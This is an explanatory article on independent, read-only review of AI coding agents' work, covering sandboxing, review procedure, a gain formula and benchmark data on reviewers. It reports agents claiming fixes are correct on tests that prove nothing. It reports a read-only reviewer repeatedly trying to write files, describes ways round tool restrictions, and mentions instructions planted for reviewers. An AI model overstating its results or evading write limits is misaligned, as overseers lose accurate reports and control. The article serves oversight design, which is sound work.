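# Read-only independent review and adversarial testing of AI agents' work

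## What an independent reviewer is and how a review runs

An independent reviewer is a person or a second AI agent that examines an AI agent's work and reports on it. The reviewer has taken no part in the work and cannot change it. The idea comes from software engineering, and most of the evidence on how well it works with AI comes from coding agents.

An agent is a language model that other software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command; the harness carries it out and returns the result; and the model picks the next action, until it reports that it has finished. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when the work may stop. (The programming term "test harness" refers to testing equipment and is much older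 than language models, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes.) *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Two agents can therefore share a model, a harness or both, along with any faults in what they share.

The author agent plans and produces the work. Its execution record, which many papers call the trajectory, logs its steps, tool calls and results. Some papers call the reviewer a "critic" or a "verifier".

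### Why "all tests pass" is weak evidence

UT Austin's lecture slides *Models should verify each other* give a small example of the problem. An online service has several customers, called tenants. To save time, it keeps recently used data in a cache, where each entry is stored under a key. A developer tells an agent that cache entries are leaking between tenants and asks it to fix the key. The agent edits `src/cache.py`, adds a test, runs the whole test suite with every test passing, and reports, "The fix is correct."

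The leak occurs because the key contains only a user number. User 7 at one company and user 7 at another share an entry, so one of them can receive the other's data. Adding the tenant's identifier to the key fixes this. Suppose the agent's new test stores a record for one user and reads it back. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit, because a test with only one tenant can't produce a collision. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) makes the general point that passing tests do not prove that incorrect code would have failed them, and that this matters most when one agent writes the code and the tests and then judges the tests.

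Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how common such empty passes are. They captured every check that an agent ran while repairing bugs in 110 tasks, and replayed each check on three versions of the code: the original with the bug, the agent's version at that moment, and the developers' own fix. A check that also passes on the original gives no evidence about the bug. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% carried no information about the reported bug. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent had no better evidence than such checks when it submitted its repair. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the weakness is not limited to older models. It does depend on the harness, since that share fell to 8.3% when the harness split the work into planning, execution and verification.

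Even a test aimed at the right bug can share the code's error. An agent that has misread the task may put the misreading into the program and then into the answer that the test expects. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to short programming problems and asked five smaller models to write tests. The models did this either in the session that already contained the faulty code or in a fresh context, meaning a new session with none of the earlier conversation, where they saw only the task description. Tests from the continued session exposed about 14% of the faults, and tests from the fresh context exposed 25%. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they executed explains the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that it comes from the expected answers, because tests written from the description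 alone often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others did but still caught it more. Both rates are low partly because the experiment left out the easy faults, but even the tests from the fresh context missed three quarters of those that remained.

Older models show the same gap between generated tests and tests the agent never sees. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairs that had passed generated tests (22%) then failed the withheld evaluation, as did 58 of the 176 from GPT-4o (33%).

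An agent's tests are still useful. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that tests added by agents caught 68.1% of the small bugs planted in repaired code, while older tests in the same files caught 45.6%. This measures how well the tests protect the code against later damage. The study offers weaker evidence that the code was right to begin with, because agents wrote most of these tests after the fix, and few have recorded runs showing that they failed before the fix and passed after it.

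A mistake missed in this way can also harm later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed. They completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of the chains. Requests that started from code with an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

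### One review from start to end

A review begins before the author agent starts, with a statement of the task and of what would count as done. In the cache example, the work is done when no tenant ever receives another tenant's data and everything that worked before still works. The author agent makes a plan, such as adding the tenant's identifier to the key and writing a test for it. A reviewer can already examine this plan. The author agent then does the work and reports that it has finished.

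At that moment the harness, or a script, saves a fixed copy of what the author agent has done. In UT Austin's procedure the copy is a diff, a list of all lines added and removed since a chosen starting point, including changes that the author agent has not yet committed to the project's version history. The reviewer can also read the live files, but the author agent can still change them, so without the copy nobody could tell afterwards which version the reviewer had judged.

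The reviewer starts in a fresh context. It receives the task, the criteria, the recorded diff and read-only access to the rest of the project. Tests tend to write files, so they can run in a throwaway copy. The reviewer does not receive the author agent's conversation or diagnosis. If the author agent had concluded that the leak came from entries that expire too late, a reviewer that read this first would probably check the expiry times.

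The reviewer then inspects the code, following the key from where the program builds it to every place that uses it and looking for an input that would break the fix. Here that input is two tenants with the same user number. The reviewer turns it into an adversarial test, one meant to make the work fail, and runs it on the new code and, if possible, on the old code, where the test should fail. The order of these steps may matter. Konstantinou and colleagues found that, even in a fresh session, models that saw the faulty code with the task description wrote weaker tests than models that saw only the description. This is a reason for a reviewer to write its first tests before opening the diff.

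The reviewer produces a numbered list of findings. Each finding is one specific objection, with its location, evidence and severity. A "blocker" is a finding that someone must resolve before the work can be accepted. The lecture example has three findings, and the author agent has to answer each one.

| Finding | Place | What the reviewer asks for | The author agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, blocker | `src/cache.py`, lines 42–43 | The same user number under two tenants leads to one entry: put the tenant's identifier in the key and add a collision test | Makes both changes |
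| 2, improvement | `tests/test_cache.py`, lines 18–27 | Add a test with two tenants and one user number | Objects: a test there already creates user 7 under two tenants, and it fails against the old key |
| 3, minor | `docs/cache.md`, lines 1–14 | Explain the format of the key | Accepts the point and will clarify the text |

Only the author agent edits the code. The reviewer then checks the author's answers against a new frozen copy, including the objection to finding 2. A suite with such a test could not have passed while user numbers still collided, so presumably the test was added with the fix, or one of the two agents has misread something. Running the test against both the old key and the new one would settle the question.

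The number of rounds is limited, to three in the Texas course. Reaching the limit does not count as approval. If a blocker is still open after the last round, the exact disagreement goes to a person. A person also makes the final decision to accept the work, using the chain of claims, places, answers and evidence.

### Self-checking, review, test suites and approval

People speak of an agent's work as "checked" in at least four situations that have little in common.

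The author agent may check its own work. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, from the same course, gives a typical prompt for this: "Review the change you just made. Did you miss anything?" The agent's earlier reasoning about the cache is still in its context when it answers, which makes it easier to agree with that reasoning than to question it. Experiments comparing self-checking with separate review partly support this concern.

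In a separate review, the same question goes to a new session that starts from the diff and has no earlier decision to defend. But according to the lecture, the new session is no more intelligent than the old one. Separation also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished implementations were correct, without telling them who had written the code, the models were right 53% of the time.

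A fixed test suite runs the same commands after every change. Running it involves no judgment, and the author agent's explanations have no effect on it. It can only catch problems in cases that somebody thought of beforehand. If no developer wrote a test with two tenants, the suite passes with the leak in place. Good tests are very effective where they exist. Cuadron and Gupta kept a set of tests that the agents could neither see nor edit. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair each failed request, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Cuadron and Gupta also note that hardly anyone who uses an agent has such tests ready for every request.

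A person who approves a change decides to take responsibility for it, whether they have reviewed it carefully or not at all. An engineer who sees that the test suite has passed and clicks "approve" has approved the cache fix without reviewing it. If she also reads the diff and tests the fix with two tenants, she has reviewed it too.

### Independent verification and validation

Engineers had this problem with human programmers long before they had it with agents. For critical systems, they adopted independent verification and validation, or IV&V. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the Space Shuttle's flight software, explains that verification checks whether software matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the goals of the people who will use it. A fix can pass verification and fail validation if,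 for example, the specification mentions only the cache key but data also leak by another route. The chapter describes how the US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarines while a separate laboratory checked it. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of its software engineering handbook, still requires IV&V for certain projects, including human spaceflight and those that cost more than a billion dollars, and bars any company associated with the developer from doing it.

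The standard for this work is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its editions run from 1986 to the current one, IEEE 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025). An annex to the 2004 edition divides independence into technical, managerial and financial independence (IEEE, 2005). A second AI agent can have a good deal of technical independence and some managerial independence, but it can't have financial independence on its own.

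Technical independence requires people who took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or at least examine shared tools for faults that could hide errors. An agent in a fresh context meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if it works from the task and not from the author agent's account. The third is hard to meet if both agents run on the same model, because the model is then a shared tool, and engineers have no routine way to examine it as they would a shared compiler. The likely result is shared errors, which are mistakes that author and reviewer make on the same cases more often than would happen by chance.

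Managerial independence means that the reviewer chooses what to examine, how and when, and sends its findings to the developers and management at the same time, without needing the developers' prior consent. A team can give a reviewing agent some of this independence by letting it choose what to test and by sending its full report straight to a person. The reviewer has little independence if the agent whose work is under review launches it, writes its instructions and is the only one to read its report. Even with both measures in place, the team that wants the work finished can reword the instructions or rerun the review until it gets a favourable report.

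Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the reviewer's budget. An agent has no such budget, and whoever runs it decides how much time and computation it gets. This kind of independence can therefore exist only between organisations, for instance where a customer pays for the review and runs it.

A second agent run by the same team is closest to what the standard calls internal IV&V, in which the developer uses other staff from its own organisation. IEEE rates this form as only conditionally independent in all three respects, and warns that such reviewers may miss an error because they share the assumptions or the environment that hid it from the developers. The standard still allows the internal form because insiders know the system. The National Academies chapter also reports that, in the Air Force's experience, findings took longer to arrive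 the further the reviewers were from the developers. A fresh agent can report quickly, but unlike an insider, it knows nothing about the system beyond what it has been able to read.

Because independent review takes money and time, NASA requires it only for the projects where failure would be worst. UT Austin suggests a similar rule for agents, which is to use a second agent when the probability that it finds something the first one missed, multiplied by the harm of missing it, outweighs the time and money the review takes. A possible leak of customer data easily justifies a few minutes of a model's time, but an obvious one-line edit usually does not. If the second agent reads the same account and repeats the same work, the probability that it finds something new approaches zero. The rule leaves out the harm from false alarms, in which a reviewer objects to correct work and the author agent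 may then break it while trying to satisfy the objection. Such a change from right to wrong is called a regression, and enough regressions can leave the result worse than it was before the review, even if the review also finds real errors.

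## What read-only access allows and prevents

The reviewer of the cache fix could read the whole project but not change it. Whether a reviewer is actually unable to make changes depends on how someone set up the restriction. The usual methods differ most when a reviewer ignores its instructions and tries to write anyway.

| Restriction | If the reviewer tries to write anyway | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
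| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing stops it | Everything |
| List of permitted tools | It has no editing tool to call | The shell, if the list includes it |
| File permissions | The operating system refuses | An account that owns the files can restore its own rights |
| Sandbox | The operating system refuses, also for programs that the reviewer starts | Outside services, and commands that a person allows to run outside the sandbox |
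| Credentials that can only read | The outside service refuses | Local files |

### How each restriction works

An instruction such as "report problems, do not edit" works only if the model follows it. A harness can also withhold the editing tools. In Claude Code, a user can define a subagent, an agent that the main session launches with its own context, instructions and tools. Anthropic's documentation includes an example subagent that reviews code. This reviewer lacks the Edit and Write tools but has Bash, a shell that runs typed commands. The documentation includes a warning that the reviewer can still change files through Bash, and one short command can empty `src/cache.py`.

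Tool lists also fail in ways that are easy to miss. If the user turns on a subagent's persistent memory, Claude Code gives it back Write and Edit so it can keep notes. Claude Code also silently ignores misspelled settings, so a list of forbidden tools under the wrong name has no effect. A reviewer that can launch subagents may get one of them to write for it, and Anthropic advises leaving out the tool that launches them as well.

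The main session can also override the reviewer's permission mode, the setting that decides which actions need a person's approval. For example, when the main session runs in "auto" mode, the reviewer subagent does too, whatever its own definition specifies. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes a check for this in its steps for adding a read-only reviewer, because interactive sessions start in auto mode by default.

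A more selective barrier is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each command and that can block it. Anthropic's example lets a subagent query a database but rejects any command containing an operation from a list of database writes. This works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, but only for the operations on the list. If the user forgets to make the script executable on macOS or Linux, the hook blocks nothing.

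With file permissions, the operating system, rather than the harness, controls which user accounts may write to each file. It applies the same rule to editing tools and shell commands. This helps if the reviewer runs under a separate account. On one person's computer, though, the reviewer and the agent under review usually both run under that person's account, and an account that owns a file can restore its own write permission.

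A sandbox restricts the running program instead. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page on the company's coding agent Codex, explains that the limits also apply to the programs Codex starts, such as version control and test runners. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex won't run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) tested read-only restrictions on real products. The Claude reviewer had no write tools. Codex, which ran under a read-only setting, tried to write in all five trials. Every attempt failed, and none of the test repositories changed. The trials show that a model in a read-only role may try to write, and that the sandbox then has to stop it. Because they were designed to probe the barrier, they don't measure how often a reviewer tries to write in ordinary use.

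A sandbox on one machine does not control what the reviewer does elsewhere, and the reviewer may hold a key to the team's shared repository or a password for its database. OpenAI notes that its permission profiles cover local commands, while connectors to outside services have their own controls. The dependable way to restrict access to those services is to use a credential that the service itself limits to reading. A reviewer inspecting the stored data in the cache example should therefore use a database account without write permission.

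### Running tests without changing the work

Removing the shell would close the largest gap in a tool list, but the reviewer could then only read code, not run it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-5 reviewer at OpenAI that could read the whole repository and run code, whereas most earlier attempts had supplied only the diff. The reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. It received both abilities together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from running code and how much from reading more of it.

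A reviewer that can't run tests also has to trust the author agent's results. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program game logic, uses a review agent to check new tasks. The review agent is instructed to rerun every reported result, because reported and measured values had disagreed more than once during the project. It does this in the benchmark's containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and programs. It then recommends that the task pass, go back for hardening or fail, and a person decides.

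Test runs write compiled files, logs and temporary databases. If the disk is read-only, some tests fail for that reason alone, and a careless reviewer could report the failure as a fault in the work. Codex's read-only mode avoids this by asking a person before it runs any command, which soon becomes tedious. A custom permission profile can instead keep the project readable and make only the system's temporary folder writable, which is enough for tests that write nowhere else.

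A disposable copy works more generally. For the cache fix, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The harness picks the last saved state of the project from before the author agent's change. In git, the usual version control program, this is called a commit.
2. It records the diff between that commit and the present files, with new files and uncommitted edits included.
3. It makes a fresh copy of the project at the old commit, applies the recorded differences, and computes an identifier from the resulting contents.
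4. The reviewer gets full write access to the copy and none to the original.
5. The harness saves the report, with the text of any test that the reviewer wrote, and deletes the copy.

The reviewer can now add the test with two tenants, run it and break things on purpose. It can run the same test on the old code in a second copy that lacks the recorded differences. Without copies, the quickest way to try the old code is to switch the author agent's folder back to it, and a careless git command would then destroy any edits the author agent has not committed. "Read-only" therefore describes the reviewer's access to the work under review, and the reviewer can still write freely elsewhere.

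Claude Code has a setting that gives a subagent its own worktree, a second folder that git attaches to the same project. It runs the subagent's shell commands there and blocks those that would run in the main folder or redirect git to it. However, git fills a new worktree from a commit, so the author agent's uncommitted edits are missing until someone applies the recorded differences. A reviewer that starts before then will test the old code and report that the leak is still there. Worktrees also share their branches and history with the original, unlike a separate clone or a container. According to Anthropic, when the feature that runs several agents as a team is on, a subagent to which Claude gives a name can start in the main folder even though its definition specifies a worktree.

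Deleting the copy afterwards is safer as well as tidier. OpenAI warns that scripts and build steps written inside a sandbox are sensitive because other tools or people may later run them outside it. If the reviewer's new test is worth keeping, the author agent can copy it from the report into the project.

### The version reviewed and the version accepted

The recorded diff in UT Austin's procedure guards against edits that the author agent makes during the review, but a small gap remains because the reviewer reads the surrounding files from the live project. If the author agent changes a function that calls the cache during the review, the reviewer may combine a diff from one version with files from another and report a fault that neither version has. Copying the whole project or pausing the author agent prevents this.

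The reviewer also has to receive the complete recorded version. Xu and Chen had earlier found that their software could report a successful review when the reviewer had received only part of the input. When they cut the input off at four different points, the old software accepted all four reviews and the repaired software rejected them. A harness that computes the identifier from what the reviewer received would detect such a cut.

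After the review, the team should use the same identifier to determine which version it may accept. Suppose the reviewer's only remaining objection is the minor one about documentation. The author agent clarifies the text and also tidies a line in `src/cache.py`. If the team then accepts the current version, it accepts code that no reviewer has seen. The team can quickly detect the change by comparing the identifier in the report with that of the version it is about to accept. Someone then has to review at least the difference.

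Codex supports this well if the author agent commits its work first. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes a `/review` command that can examine a single commit, which the user selects by its hash. The command can also examine uncommitted changes, but then it covers whatever is in the folder at that moment, and the user has to record the version separately.

Even when the identifier matches, merging can produce a version that nobody has tested, for example if a colleague has meanwhile added a second place in the program that builds cache keys. Rerunning the tests after the merge, including the new two-tenant test, gives some protection.

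### Reasons for withholding write access

A reviewer that finds the tenant identifier missing from a key could add it in seconds, but there are two arguments against letting it do so. The first is that it could make repairs silently, and a UT Austin class quiz uses a reviewer with this power as a wrong answer. If the reviewer fixes the key and reports no problems, the record shows a clean review, and the author agent may keep building keys the old way elsewhere. The second is that no independent reviewer has examined the repair, because the only one available wrote it. The second argument seems stronger, because logging each edit would reveal the repair but still leave it unreviewed.

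A reviewer may also make its repair in the wrong place. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, built a program that generates tasks for testing agents on business software, and a reviewing agent that audits the tasks before they join the collection. For each task, the reviewing agent reads the instruction, the starting data, the reference solution and the scoring program, and looks for disagreements among them, such as a rule in the instruction that the scoring program never checks. The agent reports its findings in order of severity, each with the exact mismatch, the evidence, the likely effect and a concrete fix. Its report also includes open questions, a pass or fail for each task, and the results of test runs. One run checks that an agent that does nothing gets no credit, and another checks that the reference solution gets full credit.

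This reviewer changes no code unless the user explicitly asks for fixes. It recommends fixing the source files that generate the tasks rather than the individual tasks. If only one task were corrected, the generator would produce the same fault in the next batch.

Rana and Ivanov give traceability as their reason for reporting first. Every change to the collection then comes either from an update to the generator or from a manual fix that someone has reviewed. Two writers with separate accounts could also leave a traceable history, so traceability alone does not require a read-only reviewer. A single writer is simpler and works even where all agents commit under one person's name, but the history is then only as trustworthy as the restriction that keeps the reviewer from writing. Rana and Ivanov describe a default behaviour, not a technical barrier, so a user who needs certainty should compare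 the files before and after the review.

Keeping the work unchanged during review is a weaker reason for read-only access than it first appears. A reviewer that edits as it reads partly judges its own work, and its comment about line 42 may refer to a line it has since moved. But the author agent can change the work just as easily. Reviewing a recorded copy solves both problems, even if the reviewer has write access to the original.

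Protecting evidence is a stronger reason. A reviewer could delete a failing test that it considers mistaken, or reset a database to get a clean start, as testers often do. Neither action does any harm in a disposable copy. The author agent's execution record needs the same protection, and it is often stored outside the project folder.

Evidence can also be missing because no program saved it. Xu and Chen found that their software had counted a review as complete whenever the verdict was well formed, even if the reviewer's program had ended with an error. The software had not stored how each attempt ended, so they could not work out how many reviews this had affected. A reviewer without write access can't keep such records, so the harness has to.

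### The cost of another round

When a reviewer can't edit, the author agent has to make each repair, which then needs a second check. This applies even to a one-word correction, unless the team accepts small changes unchecked. Including a concrete fix in the report, as in Anchor, leaves the author agent less to work out, but the repair still needs the second check.

OpenAI separates review from repair in its products too. On the command line, `/review` launches a dedicated reviewer that reports findings without changing any files. On GitHub, Codex posts its review first, and OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that users can request fixes in another comment. In one OpenAI example, several agents share a review, and the agent that explores the code and gathers evidence runs in a read-only sandbox.

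The extra round lets the author refuse a change. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. They probably ignored some correct comments, but a reviewer with write access could have turned every comment into an edit, including the mistaken ones. The extra round is also unnecessary when the reviewer finds nothing material. In Xu and Chen's pilot, the reviewer had a material finding in 8 of 20 development turns, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere between 19% and 64%.

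No published experiment seems to have compared the same reviewer with and without write access. Trębacz and colleagues varied what the reviewer could read and run, and Xu and Chen checked whether the barrier held. A direct test would give one model the same faulty work under both conditions, score the final versions with tests that neither agent had seen, and count regressions and cost. It is unclear which condition would produce better code, since a reviewer that has just reproduced a fault may be well placed to fix it, while the author agent may know why the code looks as it does. For now, the case for the restriction is that it makes clear who changed what and keeps one party that has written none of the code.

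### What a read-only reviewer can still do

A reviewer with read-only access can still read any passwords in the files. The harness normally sends what the reviewer reads to the company that runs the reviewer's model, so if a different company runs the agent's model, the project's secrets are exposed to one more party. The reviewer may also quote a password in its report.

Codex's permission profiles therefore allow a third setting, "deny", which stops commands from reading or writing a file. A user can apply it to every file ending in `.env`, where many projects keep their passwords, and leave the rest of the folder readable. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for these files before the sandbox starts. It searches only to a depth the user sets, so a deeper file could remain readable. Profiles also block network access unless the user enables it. This stops the reviewer's commands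 from sending a secret elsewhere, but the model can still see any secret the commands read.

A disposable copy also helps here if the harness makes it from the version history, because projects usually configure git to exclude password files. Tests that need a password will then fail until someone supplies a harmless substitute.

The work may also contain text written as instructions to the reviewer, and a reviewer that follows them can give a false verdict without writing to any file.

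## When a review improves the result, and how many errors reviewers detect

Five numbers decide whether a review leads to more repairs than regressions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the author agent's outputs that are wrong | 30%, then 5% |
| d | Detection rate: share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags | 60% |
| s | Share of flagged wrong outputs that the author agent repairs | 70% |
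| f | False-alarm rate: share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags | 20% |
| b | Share of flagged correct outputs that the author agent breaks | 25% |

### The gain from one round of review and revision

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the author agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 300 of them wrong. The reviewer flags 60% of the wrong outputs, which is 180, and the author agent repairs 70% of those, which is 126. The reviewer also flags 20% of the 700 correct outputs, which is 140, and the author agent breaks 25% of those, which is 35. After the review, 700 + 126 − 35 = 791 outputs are correct, so accuracy has risen from 70% to 79.1%.

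In general, a share p·d·s of all outputs changes from wrong to right, and a share (1 − p)·f·b changes from right to wrong. The gain is the difference:

gain = p·d·s − (1 − p)·f·b

Now suppose the same reviewer examines the work of a better author agent, which gets only 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The review leads to 21 repairs, but the reviewer now also flags 190 of the 950 correct outputs, and the author agent breaks 47 or 48 of those. Accuracy falls 2.65 points, from 95% to 92.35%.

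The gain is zero when p = f·b / (d·s + f·b), which here is 0.05 / 0.47, or about 10.6%. This review helps if the author agent gets more than 10.6% of its outputs wrong and does harm below that rate. A team that switches to a better author agent but keeps its old reviewer can therefore go from a gain to a loss without noticing.

The formula also shows that reducing the reviewer's false alarms helps more when the author agent makes fewer errors. With 30% of outputs wrong, raising the detection rate d from 60% to 70% adds 2.1 points, and lowering the false-alarm rate f from 20% to 10% adds a similar 1.75. With 5% wrong, the higher detection rate adds only 0.35 points, while the lower false-alarm rate adds about 2.4.

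More rounds of review don't remove this limit. If every rate stayed the same, a second round would raise accuracy from 79.1% to 83.9%, and further rounds would bring it ever closer to 89.4%, the accuracy at the break-even point. If accuracy started at 95%, repeated rounds would lower it towards the same figure. In practice the detection rate would probably fall from round to round, because an error that the reviewer has missed once is likely to be hard for it to find.

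The formula gives every error equal weight, though errors often differ in severity. A review that prevents one data leak between tenants but causes three documentation mistakes makes the result worse by this count, yet most teams would accept that trade. The formula also counts an error as detected whenever the reviewer flags the output, even if the reviewer flagged something harmless and missed the real error. This lowers s, because the author agent then changes the wrong thing.

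### The reviewer as a gate

A team can also use the reviewer only to accept or reject outputs, with no revision. Then s and b no longer matter. Of all outputs, a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is correct and accepted, and a share p(1 − d) is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)]

With the example's reviewer and 30% of outputs wrong, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82.4%, up from 70% before the review. With 5% wrong, it rises from 95% to 97.4%. This reviewer's findings did damage in the revision loop, but using it as a gate still improves the accepted work because nobody edits anything in response to its mistakes.

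A gate rejects correct work as well as incorrect work. In the first case, the reviewer rejects 32% of all outputs, and 44% of those rejected are correct. In the second, it rejects 22%, and 86% of those rejected are correct. Someone has to redo the rejected tasks, review them again or go without the results. If the same author agent revises the rejected work, the process becomes a revision loop again, with the same regressions.

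A gate improves the accepted work whenever d is greater than f, meaning that the reviewer flags a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones. The difference d − f is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the work is correct. A reviewer that rejects everything has detection and false-alarm rates of 100%, so its J is 0. The example's reviewer has a J of 0.4. When half the outputs are wrong, the share of right verdicts is (1 + J) / 2, or 70% for this reviewer.

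J does not measure how strict a reviewer is. A reviewer with d = 23% and f = 8% has the same J, 0.15, as one with d = 95% and f = 80%. With 30% of outputs wrong, the first accepts about 88% of the work, and 74% of what it accepts is correct. The second accepts only 16%, and 90% of that is correct. A team that can easily generate many attempts and needs just one good one may prefer the second reviewer. J also does not show whether revision improves the result, since the example's reviewer had the same J when it gained 9.1 points and when it lost 2.65.

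### How many known bugs reviewers find

To measure a detection rate, researchers need work they know is wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, took such work from the history of real projects. (In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little human supervision.) Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private code collections at a large company. In each task, an agent reviews a pull request (a proposed change with a title and a description) that introduced a bug people later confirmed.

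Human reviewers pointed out half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, and the author then fixed them. The other half got past the original review. To find these, Yang and colleagues took later bug fixes and traced the lines each fix changed back to the earlier pull request that had last touched them. This method can wrongly identify a harmless code cleanup as the source of a bug, so they used a language model to discard doubtful matches. They then checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

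The agent gets a copy of the project as it stood just before the change, with all later history deleted, plus the change itself. The prompt doesn't mention that there is a bug. The agent lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of them describes the known bug. The main score counts a bug as detected if it appears among the first five findings, because developers will read only a limited number.

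| Model | Found before merging: detected | Found after merging: detected | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

The average detection rate across both kinds of bug rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to 71.9% with Opus 5 (July 2026). However, Opus 5 also wrote more than twice as many findings as its predecessors, and most of the improvement came from findings after the first. If only the first finding counts, the average rises from 36% to 42%. A review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes.

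Nobody knows how many of those extra findings are false alarms. Every task in the benchmark contains a bug, so it can't measure false alarms on correct changes, and it doesn't score findings that miss the known bug. Some of those may describe other real bugs, and others may be mistaken. Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings. With it, Opus 4.8 detected between 5 and 6 percentage points more of the bugs, and its findings rose from about 2.8 to 4.7 per review. The prompt raises d in the gain formula, but f is unknown, so it could help or hurt, depending on how good the author agent is.

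Detection fell by as much as 25.5% on the private code. These repositories are far larger than the open-source ones, and no model can have seen them in training, whereas a model might remember an open-source bug. Another measurable difference is that only 23% of the private bugs are visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute only a fifth of the drop to this difference.

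### What makes a reviewer miss a bug

Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how each property of a change or a bug affects detection when the other properties stay the same. They report the effects as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss, and an odds ratio of 2 means that the property doubles the odds. The last column shows the resulting chance of detection for a bug that would otherwise have a 50% chance.

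| Property | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The change mixes more kinds of files, such as code, tests and configuration | 0.80 | 44% |
| The change is larger (by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The change is itself a bug fix, not a new feature | 0.52 | 34% |
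| The bug concerns usability, not function | 0.45 | 31% |

The programming language and the size of the whole project made no clear difference. These are associations, so they don't prove that splitting a large change in two would make its bugs easier to find, though that seems likely. The result for bug fixes applies to the cache example, where the author agent's change is a bug fix. Yang and colleagues suspect that the reviewer pays more attention to whether the fix works than to what else it breaks.

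Most of the bugs that reviewers missed were in files they had opened. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and wrote a finding about that file in 80.2%, but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about three quarters of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only 8%. In one review of a video downloader, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on some of them, and found it worked on two of nine. The other models missed bugs of this kind, which are hard to find by reading alone.

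Some reviewers trusted what the author had written. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. In another, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. These cases support withholding the author agent's explanation from the reviewer, as the procedure for the cache fix does. But withholding the conversation isn't enough, because the author agent can leave the same explanation in its comments.

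### Verdicts on right and wrong code

Cuadron and Gupta measured false alarms as well as detection, and found much worse results. From the chains of requests, they took 109 wrong implementations written by each of ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, from another attempt. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews. A reviewer worked in a fresh container, could write and run tests, and had up to 60 model calls. It could accept the implementation, reject it or abstain.

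| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Correct implementations rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
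| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

(An abstention or an unfinished review counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection, and in the J reported here it counts against the reviewer. This is why GLM-5.3-Flash has a negative J.)

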